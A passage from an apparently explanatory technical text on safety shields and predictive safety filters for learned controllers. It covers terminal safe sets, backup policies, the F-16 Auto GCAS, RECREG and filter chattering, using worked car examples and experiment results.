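Ellipsoids and balls are convenient, but they are usually not the largest invariant sets available. When the dynamics under the backup policy are linear and the safety limits are linear inequalities, an iteration can find the largest one. It starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those from which one step leads out of the remaining set, until nothing changes. Every set in the iteration is a polytope, meaning that it has flat faces.

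For the car, suppose the backup policy brakes gently at low speed, halving the speed every second, which the brakes can do up to 4 m/s. The dynamics model then gives v' = v/2 and d' = d − 0.75v. The first set is d ≥ 0. One round tightens this to d ≥ 0.75v, the next to d ≥ 1.125v, and the one after that to d ≥ 1.3125v. The factor approaches 1.5 but never reaches it, so every set in the sequence is slightly too large. A program that stopped after ten rounds would return a set that is not invariant, and from some of its states the car would hit the wall.

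If d ≥ 1.5v, then d' = d − 0.75v ≥ 0.75v = 1.5v', so the limit still holds after the step. The states with v between 0 and 4 m/s and d ≥ 1.5v therefore form a terminal safe set that includes states in which the car is moving. With a horizon of three steps, the car can now reach 10 m/s instead of 6, because it only has to slow to 4 m/s by the end of the simulation.

Polytopes can be hard to compute with in high dimensions. Even a box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners. A zonotope is a polytope formed by adding to a centre all combinations of a list of vectors, with coefficients between −1 and 1. The box needs only 12 such vectors. A linear step multiplies each vector by a matrix, and a disturbance adds more vectors to the list, so a program can follow a zonotope through many steps with little computation. But the overlap of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, which complicates the iteration.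 Zonotopes are therefore more useful for calculating where the system can go from a proposed set than for constructing the largest set.

Finding a terminal safe set is even harder for nonlinear systems. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives two main reasons: the sets are generally not convex, and they must withstand uncertainty.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can handle such systems. It assigns to every state x the smallest safety margin W(x) that the system will ever have from there if the controller always acts as well as possible. In discrete time and without disturbances, W satisfies

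W(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of W(f(x, u)) },

where m(x) is the margin at this moment, such as the distance to the wall. A program starts with W = m on a grid of states and applies the formula until the values settle. The states with W ≥ 0 form the viability kernel. For the car at even speeds, W is the familiar margin d − v²/4. The maximising action also supplies a policy that keeps the system in the kernel. To allow for disturbances, the designer treats them as an opponent who always picks the worst one.

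The drawback is the exponential growth in grid points described earlier. A designer who could compute the whole kernel could look up whether the next state is in it, without simulating a recovery. Schoellig and colleagues note that predictive safety filters need only a local invariant set at the end of the plan. Even a local set can be difficult to find if it depends on obstacles the robot has only just seen. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies the main challenge as constructing a valid terminal set for the current environment while the robot is running.

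### Learned sets

A neural network can approximate the largest invariant set in dimensions too high for a grid, but the learned set is generally not invariant, even if it lies entirely inside the true one. Suppose a learned set for the car contains the whole viability kernel except the states with speeds between 3 and 5 m/s. The car can stay safe forever from every state in this set. But at 9 metres from the wall and 6 m/s, only full braking avoids a crash, and it brings the car to 4 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, which is outside the set.

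In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a robot arm. They used a set of states from which the arm can come to rest within 45 steps without hitting anything. To find the edge of this set, they chose random joint positions and a random direction of movement, then used an optimiser to find the highest speed from which the arm could still stop. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to predict this speed from the positions and direction. A state belongs to the learned set if its speed is below the prediction by at least a chosen safety margin.

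With four moving joints, the network's training set had 600,000 points and took about 10 hours to generate on a 32-core machine. With five joints, it had 1.2 million points and took about 72 hours. In a test of 100,000 states near the edge of each safe set, the solver could not satisfy the condition for control invariance at 0.91% of the states with four joints and 0.72% with five.

Lunardi and colleagues relax the condition by defining wider classes of sets, which the system may leave for a few steps as long as it can return. They prove that suitable controllers remain safe with these sets. Failures of the weakest condition fell to 0.02% and 0.071%, but the proofs require it to hold everywhere.

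They therefore add a way to abort. If the optimiser finds no new plan that ends in the learned set, the arm follows its last valid plan to the end while the computer works out how to bring it to rest from there. This works if the arm can always stop in time from the learned set and the computer finds the stopping path quickly enough; the set need not be invariant. In simulation, finding the path took less than the available 5 milliseconds in 99.76% of cases.

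In 400 simulated reaching tasks, a controller with no terminal condition and a 15-step horizon hit an obstacle or a joint limit in almost 70% of runs. A controller that required every plan to end at rest never failed, but with a 45-step horizon its combined measure of tracking error and effort was more than 30% above the optimum. The safest controller with a learned terminal set failed in under 2% of runs once the safety margin exceeded 30%, and its combined measure was roughly 15 to 18% above the optimum.

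MPS gains less from this trade because, as Lunardi and colleagues point out, it can perform well even with an extremely small terminal set. A smaller set does require a longer simulation. A learned set like theirs also has the obstacles built in. To vary the safety margins around joints and obstacles, they changed the simulated environment instead of the controller, because changing the margins in the controller would have required retraining the network.

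### Testing a proposed set

Invariance concerns a single step, so a designer can test it without long simulations. The designer picks states in the proposed set, applies one step of the actual backup policy under the worst disturbances, and checks whether the next state is still in the set. States near the edge are the most likely to fail. In the earlier example of a backup policy that holds 2 m/s, testing the state one metre from the wall at 2 m/s reveals the fault.

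Simulating for a long time from the middle of the region is a weaker test. Li and Bastani build their terminal set this way, by fitting a box around the states that the simulated runs visit. They say this does not guarantee an invariant set, although it worked well in their experiments. The simulated runs may never have visited the corners of the box, and a run that starts in a corner could leave the box.

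Random tests can find faults but cannot rule them out. If 100,000 random states all pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.003% of states drawn in the same way would fail. But a shielded machine does not draw its states that way, and a learned policy that keeps pushing against the shield may repeatedly return to the same small region of failing states. Using an optimiser to search for the state that moves furthest out of the set is better, and proving that no state leaves the set is better still. For ellipsoids and balls, the methods above provide the proof. For neural networks, Lunardi and colleagues report that some verification methods give overly cautious bounds, while the computation needed for others grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

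During operation, a faulty set can be hard to notice because the check stops when the simulated machine enters it. If the backup policy later leads out of the set, the shield detects this only when the real machine leaves, and by then there may be no way to recover. In testing, the designer can let each simulation continue well past the point of entry. On the real machine, the shield can also check the current state at every step, which requires a second simulation. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, this check should never fail. When it does, comparing the measured state with the prediction from one step earlier helps to locate the fault. A mismatch suggests a problem with the model or the sensors. If the states match, the problem is more likely to be the terminal set or a backup policy that behaves differently from its simulation.

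## Choosing or training a backup policy

A backup policy has to bring the machine to the terminal safe set and then keep it there. Bastani gives these jobs to two policies. A recovery policy drives the machine towards the set, and a holding policy takes over once it arrives. For the car, the recovery policy brakes and the holding policy keeps the brakes on. A walking robot needs one policy to slow from a run to a stop and another to stay upright.

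The holding policy must be proved in advance to keep the machine in the terminal set, because the shield stops simulating once the machine enters that set. The recovery policy needs no such proof, because the shield simulates every recovery before relying on it. Bastani and colleagues state that their shield is safe whatever the recovery policy does, and that a better recovery policy improves only performance. A designer can therefore use a second, unverified neural network as the recovery policy.

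### What a poor recovery policy costs

If the car's backup policy brakes at −1 instead of −2, with a horizon long enough for it to stop, the car is slower but just as safe. It now needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, twice as many as before. At 40 metres and 8 m/s, the shield used to accept an acceleration to 10 m/s. Now it rejects the acceleration, because the car would need 50 metres to stop and would have only 31 left. The car brakes for seven seconds, down to 1 m/s, before the shield accepts an acceleration of +2.

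A recovery policy that accelerates towards the wall would be worse still. Every simulated recovery would fail unless it began in the terminal set, so a parked car would never move.

If training continues while the machine runs, the backup policy can stop acting as it did in the simulation, which breaks an assumption of the proof. For example, the shield might let the car go to 31 metres and 10 m/s because the recovery network brakes at −2 m/s² from there. If a training update changes the network so that it brakes at −1 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall. A safe procedure is to keep the old network until a simulation shows that the new one can also recover from the current state.

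### Fixed manoeuvres, tracking controllers and trained policies

The simplest recovery policy is a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking, climbing or changing lane. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons to prefer one. Engineers can verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and it can run on the limited hardware of older aircraft. People also trust a manoeuvre more readily if they understand it and it resembles their own training.

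A fixed manoeuvre works only in some situations. At high speed, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may still have room to change lane, unless another car is alongside. Some shields therefore choose among several manoeuvres. Designers also have to choose how severe a manoeuvre should be. Harder braking leaves the learned policy more freedom, but Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt interventions can wear out actuators and are unpleasant for passengers.

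A tracking controller follows a planned recovery path and corrects deviations from it, which requires the plan to leave some control effort in reserve. For example, a plan could have the car brake at −1.5 m/s² from 10 m/s, which takes about 33 metres instead of the 25 needed at the full −2. If the brakes deliver only −1 during the first second, the car is doing 9 m/s instead of the planned 8.5. One second at −2 brings it back to the planned speed of 7 m/s, half a metre further along than planned. If the plan had already called for full braking, the car could not have made up the difference. Keeping this reserve means that fewer states are recoverable. The controller also needs a plan to follow, which may have to come from an optimiser running on the machine.

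Some machines have no obvious backup manoeuvre or path. A car can brake hard, but it is much less clear how a running robot should move its legs to stop without falling. Reinforcement learning can find a policy for such cases. A small network is also quick to evaluate, which matters because the shield may call the recovery policy N times for each decision. But it is hard to say in advance where a trained policy will work. Full braking succeeds exactly when d ≥ v²/4, but there is no such formula for a network, so the designer can learn its limits only by simulating one state after another.

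### Bastani's training recipe

Bastani trains the recovery policy on the situations in which the shield is likely to need it:

1. Draw a starting state for the original task and run the learned policy for a random number of steps, between 0 and N.
2. Discard the state it reaches if that state is unsafe. Otherwise, start a recovery attempt there.
3. Reward the recovery policy for each step it spends in the terminal safe set, or penalise it by the squared distance to the nearest safe equilibrium.
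4. Use reinforcement learning to find the policy with the best total reward.

The distance penalty gives the training program a signal even when an attempt never reaches the set. For the car, the nearest safe equilibrium is a standstill at its present position, so the penalty is v². The policy with the smallest total penalty brakes fully until the car stops, as the designer would have chosen by hand.

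Neither reward penalises passing through unsafe states, so the policy might learn to drive through an obstacle. The recipe also keeps some starting states from which no policy can prevent a crash. For example, it keeps the car at 20 metres and 12 m/s because that state is itself safe. Both flaws can make the recovery policy worse, but the shield's simulation still rejects any recovery that fails.

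A third weakness is the random number of steps. In Bastani's experiment, N is 100 and a training run lasts 200 steps, so the recipe, taken literally, would never start a recovery from the second half of a run. The version by Bastani and colleagues draws the starting point from the whole run.

### The cart-pole experiment

In Bastani's simulated cart-pole system, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the action is the cart's acceleration. The task is to move right at a target velocity of 0.1. The safety constraint is that the pole must stay within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) of upright.

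The learned policy and the recovery policy were both neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units. Bastani trained them on 200-step runs, using the equations of motion to compute how the total reward changes with each network's weights. The holding policy was the LQR controller described earlier. The full shield had a horizon of 100 steps. For comparison, Bastani also ran the learned policy without a shield, and with a shield that had the holding policy but no recovery policy. The reward was the distance travelled, and each result is an average over 100 random runs.

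| Controller | Safety over 200 steps | Distance over 200 steps | Safety over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 100% | Greatest | Essentially zero |
| Full shield | 100% | Less | 100% |
| Shield without recovery policy | 100% | Least | 100% |

Over 200 steps, the learned policy was already safe in every run, so the shield only reduced the distance travelled. The shield helped when Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps without retraining, because the learned policy still travelled far but no longer kept the pole within the limit.

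The paper defines safety as the share of visited states that are safe, and "essentially zero" does not fit that definition. The policy was perfectly safe on the earlier 200-step task, and a long run starts with the same 200 steps, so at least a fifth of its states should be safe. The figure makes sense as the share of runs that stay safe throughout, which is the measure Bastani and colleagues use in their later paper.

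That paper repeats the long test with random noise added to the state, and reports that the learned policy behaves erratically when the cart is far to the right, where it never went during training. The shield keeps the pole up in all the runs, but it doesn't correct the learned policy's behavior in unfamiliar states, so eventually it uses only the holding policy and the cart stops making progress.

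Bastani and colleagues also varied the horizon in this harder test. A horizon of 25 did much better than none, and horizons of 75 and 100 performed similarly.

### A fixed manoeuvre in service

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a single recovery manoeuvre, the roll to wings level and pull-up that saved the unconscious student in 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it pulls up at 5 g. The system projects the path this recovery would take and takes control when that path meets the terrain on its digital map, with a safety buffer added.

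Unlike MPS, which can return control after a single step, Auto GCAS continues the manoeuvre until it finds that the aircraft will clear the terrain. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list do not include a terminal safe set. The recovery can end once the aircraft will clear the present hill, and Auto GCAS must activate again to protect it from the next one.

Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air is too large. It also stays inactive if equipment it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Each exception avoids a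 danger or disturbance but leaves the aircraft unprotected in that situation.

Needless activations, which engineers call nuisances, received particular attention. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good activation is "timely and aggressive". The two qualities go together because a harder pull-up needs less height and can therefore start later.

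In a 1995 study of how late an automatic recovery should start, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. They started a recovery when they felt they had to, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. For each recovery, the engineers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They counted an automatic activation as free of nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. The buffers must therefore be large enough to absorb errors in the map and the predicted path, but small enough that the system does not act before an alert pilot would. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

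The evidence for Auto GCAS comes from testing and service rather than from a proof like the one for MPS. Air Combat Command reports that a programme that ended in 2010 included 103 evaluation flights, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If those pull-ups were a representative sample, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

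Other counts are slightly higher. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved as of 2022. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin's developers consider only one of them definite, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022). Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system but gives no newer count.

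A fixed backup manoeuvre can take over gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* criticises abrupt switching as disruptive and instead blends the pilot's command with the backup command, raising the backup's share from zero to one as the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable states. In 14 test scenarios over five flights on a modified F-16, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, g-forces and permitted airspace. The blending filter kept the aircraft within the limits every time.

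### Learned backups with weaker guarantees

A learned recovery policy is harmless in MPS because an exact simulation checks it. Other methods replace that simulation with a learned estimate, or simulate only some of the possible outcomes. Errors in the backup policy or in the check can then cause accidents.

Recovery RL, an early example, trains one policy for the task, another for recovery, and a safety critic that estimates the risk of a future violation. The recovery policy takes over when this estimate is too high. In *RECREG*, which presents a competing method, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out that Recovery RL has no explicit safety guarantee. They also object that its critic estimates the risk of the two policies acting together, not of the recovery policy alone. An unsafe task policy can therefore cause needless overrides by raising the estimated risk of states that the recovery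 policy could easily handle.

Gameplay filters also use simulation, but they add an adversary. During training, the backup policy learns to keep the machine safe while the adversary learns to push it towards failure, for example with gusts or weak brakes. At run time, the filter simulates the proposed action, followed by the backup policy acting against the adversary, and allows the action only if the machine stays safe.

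A win proves that the backup policy can withstand that adversary's moves in the model. It covers all permitted disturbances only if the adversary has found the worst ones, which training does not guarantee. Suppose the car's brakes may deliver between 1.5 and 2 m/s², but the adversary has learned to weaken them only to 1.8. Starting 31 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the car wins the simulated match because it stops in about 28 metres. With brakes at 1.5 it would hit the wall, as in the earlier example of worn brakes. Tests against many disturbances can provide evidence that the adversary is strong, but they cannot prove it.

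#### RECREG and rules about time

RECREG trains a backup policy for rules that depend on earlier events. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that picks up a diver must surface within 30 steps, but the current frame does not show how many steps remain. RECREG adds this information to the state using a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of conditions as events occur (31 for this rule). It can then treat running out of time like any other unsafe state.

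The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, weighting late and early violations equally. At step t, the shield accepts an action if taking it and then following the backup policy would break the rule with probability below a limit ε_t. The limits add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer will tolerate. Goodall and Belardinelli state that if following the backup policy from the start would break the rule with probability below ε, the shielded system breaks it with probability at most ε.

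This bound is too small because it leaves out the risk from the start. Let ε be 10%, with limits of 5% for each of the first two steps and zero afterwards. Suppose every first action has a 9% risk of a violation, which satisfies the starting condition, and otherwise leads to a state where the backup policy has no risk. In that second state, the learned policy proposes an action with a 4% risk, and the shield accepts it because 4% is below the 5% limit. The total risk is 9% plus 4% of the remaining 91%, or about 12.6%, which exceeds 10%. A correct bound adds the backup policy's risk at the start to the sum of the limits. The designer can restore the intended guarantee by reducing the limits accordingly.

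Even with this correction, the shield must be able to calculate the risk. RECREG has three modes for small problems in which a table can list all the states:

- With known transition probabilities, the shield can calculate the risk exactly, and the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- With a model estimated from experience, the guarantee requires many visits to every combination of state and action. For 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an error allowance of 1%, the formula gives about 100 million visits to each combination, before a constant and a logarithmic factor.
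- Without a model, the program learns the risk directly. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimates converge to the right values, but this says little about safety before they have converged.

The proofs also assume that the risk of any overly risky action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. This assumption replaces the terminal safe set. It is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop, if the horizon covers the time until the crash, but much less reasonable for the bad throws in Atari Bowling.

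Goodall and Belardinelli tested the exact mode on four small problems. It met the safety target in three. In the fourth, a media-streaming task, 95.1% of runs were safe against a target of 96%, a gap no larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points. The exact mode earned more reward on all four problems than ProbShield, another method that requires known probabilities.

For larger problems, RECREG learns a model of the environment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program, and estimates risk from runs simulated in that model. RECREG's guarantee here depends on the learned model being accurate, which nobody has proved for Seaquest. In five training runs for each of two rules, RECREG scored higher than the two other safety methods tested and had a low violation rate. The diver rule is the more informative test because the other rule, which includes not running out of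 oxygen and not being hit, largely overlaps with playing well. Even an agent trained without any safety method rarely broke that other rule.

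## Searching for a new recovery plan at every step

MPS tests a proposed action against a single recovery, the one its backup policy would carry out. If that recovery fails, the shield rejects the action, even if some other sequence of actions would keep the machine safe. The predictive safety filter needs a fixed policy only inside the terminal safe set. At every step, an optimiser searches for a new sequence of N actions that leads into this set, choosing the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.

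Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, introduced the method for linear systems. Later that year they extended it to nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, where they called it a predictive safety filter.

### The optimisation problem

Write x for the current state, u_L for the proposed action, S for the safe states, U for the actions the machine can carry out and S_f for the terminal safe set. The filter chooses actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that

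minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to

x₀ = x,

x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), u_i ∈ U and x_i ∈ S for i = 0, …, N − 1,

x_N ∈ S_f.

A sequence that meets all the conditions is a feasible plan, and the problem is feasible if at least one such plan exists. The objective depends only on the first action. The other actions show that a recovery can follow it. If some feasible plan begins with u_L, the distance is zero and the filter applies the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the first action nearest to u_L that has a feasible plan. The filter solves the problem again at the next step from the new state.

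With the car at 31 metres and 10 m/s, a proposal of +2 and a horizon of six steps, MPS brakes at −2, while the filter applies −0.8. An acceleration a would take the car to 21 − a/2 metres and 10 + a m/s. For speeds between 8 and 10 m/s, it then needs 25 + 4.5a metres to stop, so it has enough room if 21 − a/2 ≥ 25 + 4.5a, which means a ≤ −0.8. Applying −0.8 leads to 21.4 metres and 9.2 m/s. The rest of the plan brakes four times at −2 and once at −1.2, and covers 8.2 + 6.2 + 4.2 + 2.2 + 0.6 = 21.4 metres, exactly the room available.

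The difference also shows on an open road. With a horizon of three backup steps, MPS made the car alternate between 4 and 6 m/s when the learned policy always proposed an acceleration of +2. A filter that plans one action and three braking steps has the same top speed, but it can hold 6 m/s by choosing an acceleration of 0.

### Why the next problem has a solution

The filter is useful only if its problem stays feasible. Suppose it is feasible now, with the plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} and the predicted states x₀, …, x_N. The filter applies u₀ and, if the model is exact, the machine arrives at x₁. Now drop u₀ from the plan and append the action that the holding policy (or terminal controller) gives at x_N:

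u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N).

This shifted plan again has N actions. It passes through x₁, …, x_N, which are all safe, and its new last state is in S_f because the holding policy keeps the state in that set. So the next problem has at least one feasible plan, and by induction so does every later one. The proof holds whether or not the solver finds a better plan.

For the car, the plan after the first step is −2, −2, −2, −2, −1.2 and then 0, which holds the car at a standstill. The argument is close to the proof for MPS, where each override takes the next step of a recovery that the shield has already simulated. Both require a feasible start and an exact model. The 2018 papers relax the exact-model assumption by tightening the constraints, which the next section covers.

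### Terminal sets that are safe but not invariant

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a terminal set that the machine may leave, as long as the holding policy keeps it safe forever from any state in the set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* gives the example of a simulated pendulum whose angle, measured from hanging straight down, must stay between −60 and 185 degrees. The terminal set contains the states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging and moving no faster than 30 degrees per second, and the holding policy applies no torque. A one-metre pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees would leave the set, passing the bottom at more than 90 degrees per second. But from any state in the set it would swing no further than about 32 degrees, so it would stay safe.

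With such a set the shift argument fails, because the appended action may lead out of S_f. The problem can then become infeasible even though the machine is in no danger. What remains true is that the old plan without its first action still leads into S_f, in N − 1 steps. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Try to solve the problem with the full horizon N. If this works, apply the first action.
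2. If it fails, solve the problem with horizon N − 1. If the full problem is still infeasible one step later, use N − 2, and so on.
3. When the horizon reaches zero, the machine is in the terminal set. Apply the holding policy until the full problem is feasible again.

In the car example, suppose the terminal set is the states with v = 2 and d ≥ 1, and the holding policy brakes to a standstill. The car can always stop from this set, but it leaves the set as soon as it brakes. With N = 2 and the car at 9 metres and 6 m/s, the only feasible plan is to brake twice at −2. One step later the car is at 4 metres and 4 m/s, and no two-step plan ends in the set. With a horizon of one, braking at −2 takes the car to 1 metre and 2 m/s, which is in the set, and the holding policy then stops it at the wall.

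The linear version of the algorithm replays the rest of the old plan. Solving again with a shorter horizon lets the filter keep moving towards the learned policy's proposals as it works through that plan.

In the pendulum experiment, a learning program had to swing the pendulum up without overshooting. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, using a model that it updated after each attempt. The program succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the program broke the limits.

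### More recoverable states, harder computation

The optimiser can choose any recovery that MPS would accept, so with the same terminal set and number of steps, the filter can recover from at least as many states. The car gains nothing if its backup policy is already full braking. But if the backup policy brakes at only −1, the optimiser still finds the harder braking, so the filter accepts the acceleration at 40 metres and 8 m/s that MPS rejected. The aircraft that can climb or turn to avoid a mountain gains in the same way.

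Searching for a new plan at every step makes the computation harder. For a linear system whose constraints and terminal set have flat faces, Schoellig and colleagues note that the filter solves a quadratic program. This problem is convex, so any locally best plan is also the best overall. The car's problem is of this kind. For nonlinear dynamics the problem is generally not convex, and obstacles can make it non-convex even when the dynamics are simple. A car might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two plans hits it. A solver that starts from a plan on the left will usually stay on the left, even if a plan on the right would be closer to the proposal. From a bad starting point, it may fail to find any plan even though one exists.

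Schoellig and colleagues also compare the predictive filter with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which does nearly all its computation beforehand, and with control barrier functions. A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula, and this set is usually smaller than the one reachability would find. Its filter solves a small problem with a one-step condition, while the predictive filter solves a problem over the whole horizon at every step.

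### When the solver stops early

The shift argument proves that a plan exists, but the solver must still find one before the deadline. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the guarantees of predictive filters depend on timely optimisation and do not cover arbitrary solver failures. Interrupting a solver is dangerous because many methods go through plans that violate the constraints before reaching one that satisfies them.

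The filter can keep the shifted plan as a fallback and replace it only with a plan that passes a simulation in time, as in the Black-Box Simplex architecture. Safety then no longer depends on the solver. A valid but suboptimal plan is still safe, but it changes the proposed action more than necessary.

A rounding error in the last digit could also lead a solver to report that no plan exists when the car has exactly the room it needs, as it does at 21.4 metres and 9.2 m/s. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) addresses this problem for a barrier-function filter by sorting results into verified feasible, verified infeasible and unresolved, and notes that unresolved cases can arise near the edge of feasibility. A predictive filter could treat an unresolved result like a missed deadline and use the stored plan.

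In operation, signs of this failure are solve times close to the limit, solver error codes and frequent use of the stored plan. If the measured state matches the prediction and the terminal set is invariant, a feasible plan must exist, so a report of infeasibility also suggests that the solver failed.

#### A miniature racing car

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested the method under tight deadlines. They used a 1:28 scale car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The car's model had six state variables and included the sideways forces on the tyres. The filter planned 60 steps ahead and ran 80 times a second, which left 12.5 milliseconds per decision. To meet this limit, it used a real-time iteration scheme, which improves the previous solution a little at each step instead of solving each problem fully.

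In one experiment, a person drove with a joystick and deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter left the safe commands nearly unchanged and kept the car on the track. In another, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller while driving the real car. At first the network tried to cut corners and the filter often intervened, but after a few rounds of training the filter made almost no major interventions.

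The filter on the car did not have the full guarantee. The terminal set consisted of states close to steady driving along the centre line, and was invariant only while the track's curvature stayed constant. An optimiser searched for violations from 1,000 random starting points and found none, but the search did not cover the jump in curvature from one segment to the next. Tearle and colleagues also let the solver violate the track limits and the terminal condition with a penalty, so that it would always return a plan. The experiments are good evidence that the method can run fast enough on a nonlinear machine, but weaker evidence for the safety theorem. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) later included a version of this filter in an open platform for miniature cars and ran it in simulation and on the track.

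#### A walking robot

For a legged robot, the computation may take longer than the time between two decisions. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a related filter on a four-legged robot that had to avoid stepping on obstacles. The filter changes where the feet should land instead of the commands to the joints. When it predicts a collision, it simulates 512 variations of the next five footsteps in a full physics model and repeats this three times, moving towards the better ones. On a powerful graphics card, it planned three times a second, while the walking policy ran at 50 decisions a second and followed the latest planned footsteps.

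The robot can keep walking while the optimiser works, but the plan may be out of date by the time it is ready. The filter penalises collisions instead of imposing strict constraints, and it uses a learned estimate of future reward instead of a terminal safe set. It greatly reduced collisions in simulation and on the real robot, but it has no equivalent of the shift argument.

### Chattering

A filter can keep a machine safe but still make it shake. When the learned policy drives the machine towards a limit, the filter corrects the action to move it away. The policy's proposal is then safe again and goes through, so the machine returns to the limit. Engineers call this chattering, in which the applied action jumps back and forth between the proposed and corrected values.

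Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace chattering to the filter's objective, which counts only the correction at the current step. The filter may therefore approve actions that take the machine up to a limit and then need a large correction. They saw chattering even in a simulation with a very accurate model. They also warn that it can undermine safety, because rapid changes in the commands may produce motions that the engineers never measured when they estimated the model's error.

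Tearle and colleagues add a small penalty on changes in the action, which makes the plan smoother but also alters rapid commands that were safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead simulate what the learned policy would propose over the next M steps and minimise the weighted sum of the squared corrections. The constraints and the proof of recursive feasibility stay the same.

In the car example, the ordinary filter accepts +2 at 40 metres and 8 m/s, but one second later it has to replace +2 with −0.8, a correction of 2.8. With M = 2, equal weights and a horizon of seven steps, the filter would apply about +0.6 immediately and plan about +0.9 for the next step, making corrections of about 1.4 and 1.1.

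Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the idea on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. Its controller was given a path to follow that swung 1.5 metres to either side of the centre, but the filter had to keep the quadrotor within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The commands were target positions, sent 25 times a second. Each result is an average over five flights.

| | No filter | Ordinary filter | With penalty on changes | M = 10 |
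|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of change of the commands (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction (m) | | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Steps corrected, out of 497 | | 76 | 299 | 194 |

With the ordinary filter, the commands changed almost twelve times as much as with the controller alone. Near the limits, the drone oscillated over 16.3 centimetres on average, which the smoother filter, with M = 10, reduced to 3.6 centimetres. The smoother filter corrected more than twice as many steps because it started earlier and made smaller changes. Ranking the filters only by their number of overrides would therefore place it below the ordinary filter, despite the smaller oscillations.

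In simulations of a cart and pole, solving the problem took about 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5 and 60% longer with M = 10. The method also must query the policy at future states, so it does not suit a human pilot unless the designer has some model of what the pilot will do.

### Recovering after a disturbance

The filter makes the smallest possible change, so it tends to use up the whole safety margin. When the car is at 21.4 metres and 9.2 m/s, a gust that pushes it ten centimetres forward leaves it with no feasible plan. Under MPS, the car would have been at 22 metres and 8 m/s with 6 metres to spare, but only by luck, since a few seconds later it also reaches a state with no margin.

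Tightened constraints protect against disturbances up to a size the designer assumed. A larger disturbance may make the problem infeasible, leaving the filter without an action to apply. The usual remedy is to soften the constraints with slack variables, which measure how far each predicted state breaks a limit, and to penalise the slack. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems a large enough linear penalty leaves the solution unchanged whenever the original constraints can be met.

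Softening the constraints ensures that the solver can find a plan to return, but not that the machine gets back to where the guarantee holds. Suppose a gust blows a robot across a forbidden strip of floor, and every way back to the terminal set crosses the strip. A plan that crosses now and a plan that crosses three steps later have the same total slack. If the learned policy keeps proposing actions that hold the robot in place, the filter can choose the later crossing at every step, and the robot never goes back.

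Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, remove this flaw. Let c(x) ≤ 0 describe the safe states. Their filter first finds the smallest total violation,

h(x) = min { α ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖ },

over all plans that respect the dynamics and the limits on the actions and satisfy

c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i for i = 0, …, N − 1, and h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N,

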